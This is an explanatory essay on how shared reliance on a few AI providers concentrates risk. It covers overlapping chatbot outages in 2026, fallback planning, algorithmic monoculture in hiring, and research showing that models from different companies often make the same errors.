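| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | Fix in place by 8:17 am, incident closed at 9:15 am | Routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from ChatGPT's failure to Claude's recovery. If OpenAI's fix worked as soon as engineers applied it, the worst of the overlap lasted 34 minutes. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, noted that Google never reported an outage.

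SpaceX confirmed that the Memphis outage caused the problems with Grok. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that the company also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, because in May it agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and Claude's errors began seven minutes before xAI reported a problem. So the Memphis outage probably caused many of Claude's errors. But Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, and it also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

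The link to ChatGPT is much weaker. ITPro reported a theory circulating on X that people who could not use Claude or Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier morning when ChatGPT failed and Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, also had trouble but recovered sooner. That would fit the same theory if ChatGPT's users had moved to the other two services.

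But OpenAI's systems can fail like this without extra traffic from a competitor's customers. On 14 July, OpenAI mistakenly sent far too much of its web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and people could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. A similar error could have caused the failure on 3 September. Both explanations could also be true, because a mistake that does no harm on a quiet morning might cause an overload on a busy one. Comparing the number of requests that reached ChatGPT in those 80 minutes with the number in the same period on earlier Thursdays would help to show whether displaced users contributed.

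Claude and ChatGPT outages could overlap by chance. As a rough calculation, suppose Claude has one three-hour outage a week. A ChatGPT outage that starts at random then has a 1.8% chance (3 hours out of 168) of starting while Claude is down. If both services fail only in a 50-hour working week, when traffic is heavier and engineers are making changes, the chance is 6%. If ChatGPT also fails every week, such overlaps should happen between one and three times a year. ChatGPT's September outage was unusually large, though, with more user reports than any other ChatGPT outage in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A link is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it.

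If displaced users did overload ChatGPT, failures can spread between providers that share no supplier, much as forced sales spread losses between hedge funds in August 2007. Even if they didn't, two competing products, Claude and Grok, may have depended on the same building in Memphis, so a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude could have lost both in the outage there.

Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, had problems that morning and attributed them to Grok and Claude. But there is little sign of serious harm. Duke's IT office simply posted updates until the services returned (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). In an undated notice about an outage of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa reported no direct effect on campus and suggested alternative tools for critical tasks. Most work people do with chatbots can wait a few hours. The September outages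 were too short to show how a week-long outage would affect work that can't wait that long.

### How often do AI services fail?

Downdetector is a website where people report that a service isn't working. The company behind it, Ookla, analysed 3.72 million American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). It counted a day as a major disruption if a service received more than ten times its normal number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

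This is weak evidence that the services became less reliable. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* explains that the normal number of reports is the service's own median, so growth can push a service over the threshold. If a service with a median of 20 reports a day grows to ten times as many users and stays equally reliable, an ordinary day brings about 200 reports, and a slightly bad one counts as a major disruption. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude had received almost no reports in early 2025. The other three services together went from at most six days to 12.

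As NoCode.tech points out, the count doesn't measure uptime. It treats a problem that lasts an hour the same as one that lasts a day, and it misses failures that no person notices. If an insurer's software sends claims to a model overnight and gets errors back, nobody reports the failure on Downdetector.

Ookla's records could also be used to measure how often services fail together. Claude had major disruptions on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, and Gemini had them on seven. If Gemini's days fell at random, about three should coincide with Claude's. An overlap of six or seven days would suggest a shared cause or a shared surge of users. Checking this would require only the dates of the disruptions.

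Luke Kehoe, who led the analysis, argued that firms using AI take on the cloud provider's risk as well as the AI provider's. An outage on 23 July fits his argument. OpenAI (2026) traced it to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which cut traffic to and from one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption. ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API were not fully back until nearly seven hours after the outage began.

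### What interruptions reveal about reliance

In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data-protection authority objected to it on privacy grounds. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses this unexpected interruption as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries who kept access. It tracks the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where they store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. At the same time, searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

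The result is less solid than it looks. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023, and programmers give them more of the work. The recovery in the first study doesn't carry over to a case like June 2026 either, because Italians could reach ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country, which doesn't help when the provider disables a model for everyone.

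Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. They inferred that some investors use ChatGPT to interpret news before they trade. Many people's private use of ChatGPT had a measurable effect on the market, though no one had put it in charge of anything there. The researchers call this "early evidence" in their subtitle, and a few hours of reduced trading is far from harm.

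Both studies cover only the first hours or days without a model, so they can't show what happens once a firm has lost the people who used to do the work.

### Cut-offs by decision

Some users lose a model because someone decides to cut them off specifically. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic's relationship with the US government broke down in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. This is almost the reverse of a British critical-third-party designation, which puts a supplier under supervision so that firms can keep relying on it. Like the insurer with three vendors, a defence contractor affected by such a label may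 not know which of the products it buys use Claude.

Commercial rivalry can have a similar effect. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. The proposed date of 12 November gave Cursor 76 days to prepare, whereas Fable 5's users had none. Cursor already offered other companies' models, so it could lose OpenAI's and stay in business. But it would then depend more on the rest, including Claude and Grok, which had failed together on 3 September.

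A cut-off aimed at one deployer becomes a shared failure when that deployer is a vendor, because every customer who relied on the vendor's link to the model loses it on the same day. As with any withdrawal, advance notice lets customers leave at different times.

### Finding a replacement

After the September outages, analysts most often recommended multi-sourcing, or using more than one provider. Suppose each of two providers is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for less than an hour a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a data centre they both rent, both are down for about 18 hours. A second provider is still worth having, but it removes about four-fifths of the downtime instead of 99%. A firm choosing a backup should therefore check where it runs as well as who sells it.

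An account with a second provider works as a backup only if the firm has prepared to use it. Ticong notes that software built on one provider's API switches automatically only if engineers have set up the switch beforehand. She suggests that firms test their fallback by temporarily removing the main model from a task and checking that employees can finish without requesting new access or rewriting their instructions. Lawyers in The National Law Review add that a firm may need to check its promises to customers and its data-handling rules before it sends work to another model. They also warn firms to check their software's fallback settings, which might still point to the suspended model. Even a backup that responds promptly may give different answers from the first model or share some of its mistakes.

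**An older model from the same provider** was the obvious fallback in June and needed the least preparation, since many deployers had used Opus 4.8 until that week. It was less useful in September. Anthropic's updates, which appear in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), list only Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 as affected, but IBTimes Australia and Schoon also reported trouble with Opus 4.8. An older version protects a deployer if the provider withdraws the newest one. It offers little protection if the provider's computers fail, and none if a government shuts out the provider.

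**An open model on the deployer's own machines** keeps working in all of these cases. Some commentators recommended small ones after the September outages. A small model could probably sort a law firm's email, and the firm could run it on a single office computer. Reading complicated claims may need a larger model, and the expensive hardware to run it would sit idle most of the year. A firm that planned to rent the hardware only when its usual model became unavailable would be competing for it with everyone else who had the same plan.

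### If everyone switches at once

Rival providers' spare capacity, like the pool of temporary workers, may run out if thousands of firms need it in the same hour. Suppose the provider that fails normally handles a share *s* of all the work, and the others normally use a fraction *u* of their capacity. Measured against the total amount of work, the others have a capacity of (1 − s)/u. They can take on everything only if that is at least 1, which means

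u ≤ 1 − s

If a provider handling half the work fails, its rivals can take over that work only if they normally use no more than half their capacity. The last column of this table assumes that they normally use 80% of their capacity and that every displaced customer tries to switch.

| Failed provider's share of the work | Most its rivals can use normally and still absorb it | Displaced work served if rivals are 80% busy |
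|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | all |
| 20% | 80% | all |
| 30% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

Providers don't publish how busy they are, but there are signs that capacity was short in 2026. A company that rents all of a competitor's data centre presumably needs more capacity than it has. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to restrict the restored Fable 5 to customers who paid by use, and that an engineer there said it would return to ordinary subscriptions when "capacity allows". For about three hours on 16 June, four days after the suspension, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, saw messages that their chosen model was at capacity, according to IsDown's *Codex "Selected Model is at Capacity" Error* (2026). No evidence connects these messages to customers leaving Anthropic.

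Providers can free up some capacity in an emergency by slowing down free users, postponing work that isn't urgent, or sending simple requests to smaller models. They would have to decide whose requests come first, and a large bank with a contract that guarantees capacity would probably do better than a small insurer that had just opened an account.

The withdrawal of one model is easier to absorb than a data-centre failure. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, the computers that had run it could run Opus 4.8 for the same customers. On 3 September the Memphis computers were down, so the remaining machines had to do more of the work. An outage at a provider's main data centres lasting even half as long as the June suspension is therefore a greater danger.

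People are the one fallback that needs no computing capacity, provided they have kept in practice. If an insurer's employees handled claims by hand one working day a month, the insurer would lose roughly 5% of the labour the model saves. Managers would also learn how many claims the remaining staff can settle in a day. If they can settle only a quarter of the usual number, the insurer can decide in advance which claims to handle first, perhaps those from people whose homes are uninhabitable, and estimate how many days it can last before the backlog harms someone.

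Neither this drill nor the one Ticong suggests tests the worst case, because a firm that rehearses alone has the rival provider's spare capacity and the staffing agency to itself. A better test would be a joint exercise, in which a regulator warns the rival providers and then asks every insurer that uses a given provider to switch to its fallback during the same hour. The first one should probably be on a quiet Sunday.

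## Can many separate decisions add up to a power nobody granted?

Even without an outage, a shared model can harm people who didn't choose to use it, if many organisations follow its recommendations about the same person. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which rejects half its applicants at the first stage. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If they all use one screening model that gives the same verdict each time, the chance is 0.5.

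Suppose ten employers each reject about half of the same 1,000 applicants. If they decide independently, about one person would be rejected by all ten, but if they share a model, 500 would be. No employer would notice the difference, because each rejects about 500 people either way. Each employer can refuse a person only one job, but a shared model can keep that person out of all ten, even though nobody decided that it should. The model's vendor could change who gets an interview at all ten companies by moving one cut-off score. How much this matters depends on how many other employers are hiring and how they choose.

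### Why each employer adopts the shared tool

Employers can end up sharing an algorithm without anyone pushing them to. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that competing firms can each have a good reason to adopt the same algorithm even when they would all do better without it.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm sold by a single vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Total welfare is the combined quality of the two people they hire.

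A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks that candidate near the bottom.

| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Firm 2's chance | Chance that one of them does |
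|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own recruiter | Own recruiter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm | Own recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

If firm 2 uses a recruiter, firm 1 raises its chance of hiring the outstanding candidate from 37.5% to 52.5% by switching to the algorithm. If firm 2 uses the algorithm, firm 1 has a 35% chance with the algorithm and 32.5% with a recruiter. The algorithm is therefore firm 1's best choice whatever firm 2 does, and the same is true for firm 2. Both adopt it, and each ends up with a 35% chance, less than the 37.5% each had when both used recruiters. Two recruiters give the candidate two separate chances of being noticed, but if both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the candidate whenever it does.

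Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on that list. This makes a firm that hires second prefer a new, independent ranking to the next name on its rival's list. Second, a firm must do better against a less accurate rival, because that rival more often leaves the best candidate available.

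The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. If one firm uses it, the other prefers its own recruiter. As the algorithm improves, the other firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as it would by switching to a recruiter while its rival kept the algorithm. Both would do better if they both used recruiters. With a slightly better algorithm, adopting it is each firm's best choice, but total welfare is lower than with separate recruiters. In the example, this happens when the algorithm's accuracy is between 67% and 75%. Above 75%, both firms gain from sharing it.

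This loss can happen without any shock, such as a bug in the algorithm, a service failure or a change in the job market. But the theorem proves only that a harmful range of accuracy exists, and real screening tools may fall outside it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) sets a limit on the welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture* (elmerdata, 2026), a blog post on this research, gives the limit as a factor of two, so the firms always achieve at least half the best possible total. That is reassuring for employers, but welfare here means the quality of the people hired, so it doesn't count what happens to an applicant whom every firm overlooks.

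### Measuring who fails everywhere

*Picking on the Same Person* introduced a measure for these applicants, called *outcome homogenization*. It divides the observed rate at which every decision-maker fails the same person by the rate expected if they failed people independently:

H = (share of people whom all decision-makers fail) ÷ (product of the separate failure rates)

In the hiring example, a "failure" is a rejection, and H is 0.5 ÷ 0.5¹⁰, or 512. If the employers decided independently, H would be 1.

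H does not measure how much harm is done. Suppose each of ten employers rejected 90% of applicants. If they decided independently, 35% of applicants would be rejected by all ten. If they shared a model, 90% would be, so H would be only 2.6. Yet the shared model would shut out 55 more people in every hundred, compared with 50 more in the original example.

H can also be high when employers share nothing. Suppose half the applicants are weak, and each employer independently rejects 90% of the weak ones and 10% of the strong ones. Each employer rejects half its applicants overall, but about 17% of applicants are rejected by all ten, so H is nearly 180. A high H therefore means that some people are rejected everywhere, but a shared model may not be the reason.

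*Picking on the Same Person* varied what models shared to find out why they fail the same people. In one experiment on American census records, the researchers trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained all three models on the same people's records in one version, and each model on different people from the same data in the other. Models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, but their average accuracy was almost the same, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The effect was much weaker when the researchers looked at racial groups instead of individuals, and in some runs sharing records made no difference.

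Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on homogenization. When the researchers trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the models built from scratch failed the same people most often, although the researchers had expected sharing a foundation model to increase homogenization. On text, homogenization was highest when they left the foundation model's weights unchanged and trained only a small final layer, and lower when they adjusted some or all of the weights. These were laboratory tasks with older models, so the results don't establish a firm rule about what happens when many companies build on one model.

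Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. According to Stanford HAI, they used 1.7 million data points from 11 datasets, covering nine models for text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. In every setting, the models all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one company improved its model, the gains were mostly on cases that other companies' models already got right.

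Some of these cases were probably hard for any system. Most speech software, whoever makes it, will fail on a mumbled recording. But Toups and colleagues found that ambiguity and human error explained only part of the pattern. They also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models succeeded and failed together more often than chance would predict for darker skin, and slightly less often than chance would predict for lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no racial gap of this kind. However, two doctors are a very small comparison group, and none of the datasets followed people as they applied for anything.

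### Employers that shared one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model then either recommends an applicant or doesn't. If an applicant applies for another position within 330 days, pymetrics reuses their game results.

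On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation, but 10% got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence at the average rate. The four-position figure is more reliable because it covers almost 36,000 people, while only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates vary by position, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for that and still found clearly more people with no recommendation than independence would predict.

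Different companies shared 42 of the models, and an applicant scored twice by the same model always got the same score. Few people were, so most of the excess seems to come from different models scoring people on the same game results. The data also count positions, some of which may have been at the same employer.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ, and many employers may have good reason to reject the same weak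 candidate. Bommasani and colleagues say they could not measure how good the applicants were.

They could, however, test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. In a more realistic test, each person applied only to a random selection of positions linked to those they had really applied for. It took 25 applications to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions had been independent. So sharing this vendor made applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere, but not certain to be. A person who has to send 25 applications instead of ten still spends more time applying, and may give up first.

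Other screening vendors may have a wider reach. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used HireVue by May 2023. Those companies may not all have used the same model, and vendors rarely let outsiders check.

### What is wrong with it?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, begin by claiming that one employer's arbitrary decision does not usually wrong the applicant. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but she has no duty to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently. She would wrong applicants if she rejected them for their race or had promised to use other criteria.

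A foolish hiring rule becomes a moral problem when most employers apply it, because applicants can no longer avoid it by applying elsewhere. Losing access to most jobs or loans seriously damages a person's life, and Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. A rule that comes from a quirk in the training data has no such justification. For example, if the few graduates of one college in the data happened to be bad employees, a model might reject everyone from that college. Even a rule that does help employers find good staff may not justify shutting someone out of most jobs. The usual fairness tests compare groups, so they may miss one person whom the model always misjudges.

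It is harder to say who is responsible. Each employer did something it was entitled to do, and *Picking on the Same Person* points out that no single organisation causes the exclusion and that one acting alone can't always fix it. Still, in the hiring example, if one of the ten employers went back to deciding independently, the number of people shut out would fall from 500 to 250. But an employer might not do this, because in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, one that gives up the algorithm while its rivals keep it may get worse staff.

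Creel and Hellman propose that the screening tool choose at random, for each decision, among several about equally accurate models. If one model misjudged an applicant, a different one would then probably screen them at the next employer. Employers would lose almost nothing if the models really were equally good. But the remedy helps only if the models make different mistakes, and Creel and Hellman warn that models trained on similar data may reject the same people.

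### Do employers' own data and reviewers prevent it?

Real employers rarely use a model as it comes. They write their own instructions, add their own data and have people check the results. Two employers that ask one model to look for different skills could get different verdicts on the same person.

Training a shared model on each firm's own data may help less than one would expect. Each pymetrics client chose the employees its model learned from, and there was still an excess of people rejected everywhere. In *Generative AI Governance*, Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's foundation model Llama 2 on past hiring decisions from each of eight American firms. The copies were about as accurate as simpler statistical models but, unlike those models, showed a significant tendency to wrongly reject the same people at different firms. The original Llama 2 showed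 no such tendency, but only because it was almost useless at the task. The results are preliminary, and the summary doesn't give the size of the effect, but they are evidence that models with a shared starting point can make the same mistakes even after customisation.

Human review works better, provided that reviewers read the applications the model rejected. If they read only the recommended ones, they can't reverse any rejections. At pymetrics's clients, a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so a reviewer would have had about 1,000 rejected ones to read. At three minutes each, that would take 50 hours.

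Reading a small random sample of the rejected applications would help a great deal, though. Suppose each of the ten employers has someone read 10% of the applications that the shared model rejects and pass half of those. A rejected applicant then has a 5% chance of getting through at each employer and a 40% chance of getting through at one or more. The number of people shut out would fall from 500 to about 300. No single employer would see much benefit from its own sample.

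### Is one shared model fairer than many people?

Human recruiters are often biased, and a model may well be fairer on average. If recruiters each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, independently of one another, and a shared model wrongly rejects only 5%, a qualified person who applies for ten jobs passes an average of eight screenings with the recruiters and 9.5 with the model. But the model rejects the same 5% of qualified people at every employer, whereas ten recruiters would all reject a qualified person only about once in ten million cases. Getting one interview instead of none matters far more than getting ten instead of eight, so the more accurate system could easily do more harm.

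Human bias also varies between employers. *Picking on the Same Person* cites an earlier version of Kline and colleagues' study, in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to contact. An applicant who meets prejudice at one of those firms has a better chance elsewhere.

The model isn't necessarily fairer than recruiters, either. pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model, and its overall recommendation rates for different racial groups were close enough to satisfy the usual American test. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. This shows that an audit of a vendor's combined results can miss a problem, though not that the models broke the law or that recruiters would have done better.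 elmerdata also notes that bias audits don't measure how many employers use the same tool.

Hedden and Raghavan, who dispute the case against monoculture, have a stronger reply. As elmerdata summarises it, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however employers choose. Independent screening also favours people who can afford to apply more widely. Both points are right, but they don't address which people go without jobs. Independent mistakes fall on different people each time, while a shared model that doesn't change can keep the same people out of work for years, and long unemployment makes them harder to hire.

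According to elmerdata, the objection Hedden and Raghavan find most persuasive is that employers sharing one model may never learn that it is wrong about someone. They keep hiring the people it is confident about, so they get no evidence about the others. Independent employers would take chances on different people and see how they did. Hedden and Raghavan don't think this settles the matter, because a shared model could recommend a few applicants it is unsure about to learn from the results. However, the employer that hired them would take the risk while every other user of the model would benefit from the results, so a vendor might struggle to find clients willing to go first.

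## Do models from different companies fail independently?

If employers that share one screening model learn little about its mistakes, some of them could use another company's model, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers long before language models existed.

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

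In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee explained why programs can often fail together even if their programmers never meet. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains, some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and any program has a 10% chance of failing on each of those but only a 0.1% chance on each of the rest. Each program then fails on 1.09% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.012% of inputs. They actually both fail on about 0.1%, more than eight times as many, because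 nearly all their failures are on the hard inputs.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The tools ran 23 models between them, most of which were recent, and wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of tool, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests.

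On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in the required check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary if the points lie almost in a line.

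Using a different company's tool made identical failures only slightly less common. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools.

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 for a vote, and they conclude that N-version programming with AI is worthwhile. Much of the gain came from one very bad program, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. The remaining 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

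Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, which is consistent with most of them sharing a single fault. If all 18 have it, a randomly chosen program has a 37.5% chance of being faulty. A vote of three goes wrong when at least two members have the fault, which happens in 31% of groups. The experiment covers only one specification, with one attempt for each combination, so the exact numbers would probably change in a repeat.

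In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. Many of the models were small or fairly old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini, though the set also included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed.

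On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did. Failures overlapped less between programs from different models than between programs from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared the gain from majority voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. A vote of three versions achieved 43% of that expected gain, and a vote of five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. The absolute benefit was small, with the chance of a fully correct answer rising from 88% for one program to 91% for a vote of five.

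Votes among five programs from a single model were right 94% of the time, more often than votes that mixed models. This is probably because the strongest models supplied a large share of the programs that passed the basic tests. Mixing a good model with several worse ones can give worse answers even when it adds diversity.

The researchers left out problems that most programs solved or that most failed, so we can conclude little from the results about very easy or very hard work. Their calculation also treats all tests of one type as equally difficult. Some of the excess shared failures may therefore come from hard tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. But shared failures make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

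### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It uses two public sets of multiple-choice results. The set from Stanford's HELM project covers 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the set from the AI company Hugging Face covers 349 open models answering 12,032.

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude this agreement, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong and calculated how often they chose the same wrong answer. In this invented example, each question has four options.

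| Question | Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Both wrong? | Same wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | No | |
| 2 | C | B | B | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | D | A | D | No | |
| 4 | B | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | A | D | C | Yes | No |
| 6 | C | A | A | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | B | D | A | Yes | No |

Both models are wrong on five questions and give the same wrong answer to three of them, so their error agreement is 60%. If each had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

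Kim and colleagues also found that when two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Nearly all pairs of models agreed more often than random choices would.

The baseline is too low, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 60% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 20% each. Two models that err independently would then agree 44% of the time. Agreement would reach 60% this way only if one option attracted about three-quarters of the wrong answers on a typical question. Tempting options probably explain part of the agreement, but they could explain all of it only if wrong answers were that concentrated.

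Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models agree more often. On HELM, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more than other pairs. But if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement rose from 60% to about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points, while a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture (the model's basic design) added 8. The study dates from 2025, so it includes none of today's leading models.

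### Models that share a base

The architecture result is the closest Kim and colleagues come to comparing models fine-tuned from one base, but it is only a rough guide because two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights. Some individual pairs give clearer evidence. For example, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds the ability to read images, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

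Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A firm that bought both to get a second opinion would almost never have received one. It could have found this out without the vendors' help by giving both models the same few hundred questions and comparing their mistakes.

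Models from different companies can share weaknesses, including ones an attacker could exploit, and checking who owns each model would not reveal this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, defines an independent checker by its separate technical staff, management and finances. Two firms could meet all three conditions and still fine-tune the same base model. Even models with different bases usually learn from much of the same public text.

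Krishnan and colleagues' hiring experiment with Llama 2 suggested that extra training on a firm's own data may not make two copies of a model fail independently. Deployers get more independence from a method that doesn't learn from text, such as a fixed rule that rejects any insurance claim dated before the policy began, but such rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated.

### Correlated forecasts

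Unlike multiple-choice tests, most paid work doesn't come with a list of possible answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability forecasts instead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the chance of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

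The errors had correlations of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. If these figures measured shared mistakes, consulting all three models would be little better than consulting one. For *k* forecasters whose errors have the same variance and correlation ρ, the average is as good as that of

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. With three models and an average correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2.

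However, the correlations exaggerate how alike the models are, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of events. If half the questions resolve as yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.04, the correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. That is higher than any of Spiro's figures, so those figures can't show on their own that the models think alike.

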